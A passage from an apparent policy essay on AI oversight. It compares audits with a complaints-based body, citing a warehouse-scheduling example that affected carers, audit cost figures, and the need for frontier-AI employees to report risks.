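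The opponent is right about cost once somebody knows that carers are the problem. Until then, an auditor examines only what the client asks about, and the operator had no reason to ask about carers. A more generous client might not have thought to ask either. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that it is difficult to predict how people will use an AI system in different settings, so any audit brief written in advance will leave something out. The Illinois audit has the same limit, because the auditor checks whether a developer followed its framework, not whether the framework is good enough.

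The reply is a little too strong, because some assessors can choose their own questions. Under OpenAI's plan, METR would set its own priorities within one large training run. A careful auditor who notices something odd will usually mention it, even if it is outside the brief. But the warehouse's auditor probably wouldn't have noticed anything odd, because the records it examined did not show who was a carer.

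The delay a body causes depends mostly on when it acts. If it must approve every product before sale, a shortage of assessors will hold up good products along with bad ones. A body that acts on complaints does not delay launches, though its investigations may take a long time.

The body can also keep costs down by using audits for most of the work. A small permanent office could receive complaints and commission an auditor when a complaint raises a new question. It could then add that question to the criteria for everyone's next audit. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 warehouses use the same software, a full investigation costs 100,000 and adding a question to an audit costs 5,000. Investigating all 50 warehouses would cost 5 million, while investigating one and adding the question to all 50 audits would cost 350,000.

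This works best where people can notice that something is wrong, as the carers did. It would do less for the catastrophic risks that Illinois and the White House accord address, because the public may see no sign of a dangerous model until it causes a disaster. The developer's own employees are the most likely to notice earlier, so a complaints office for frontier AI would need to let them talk to it without telling their employer first.
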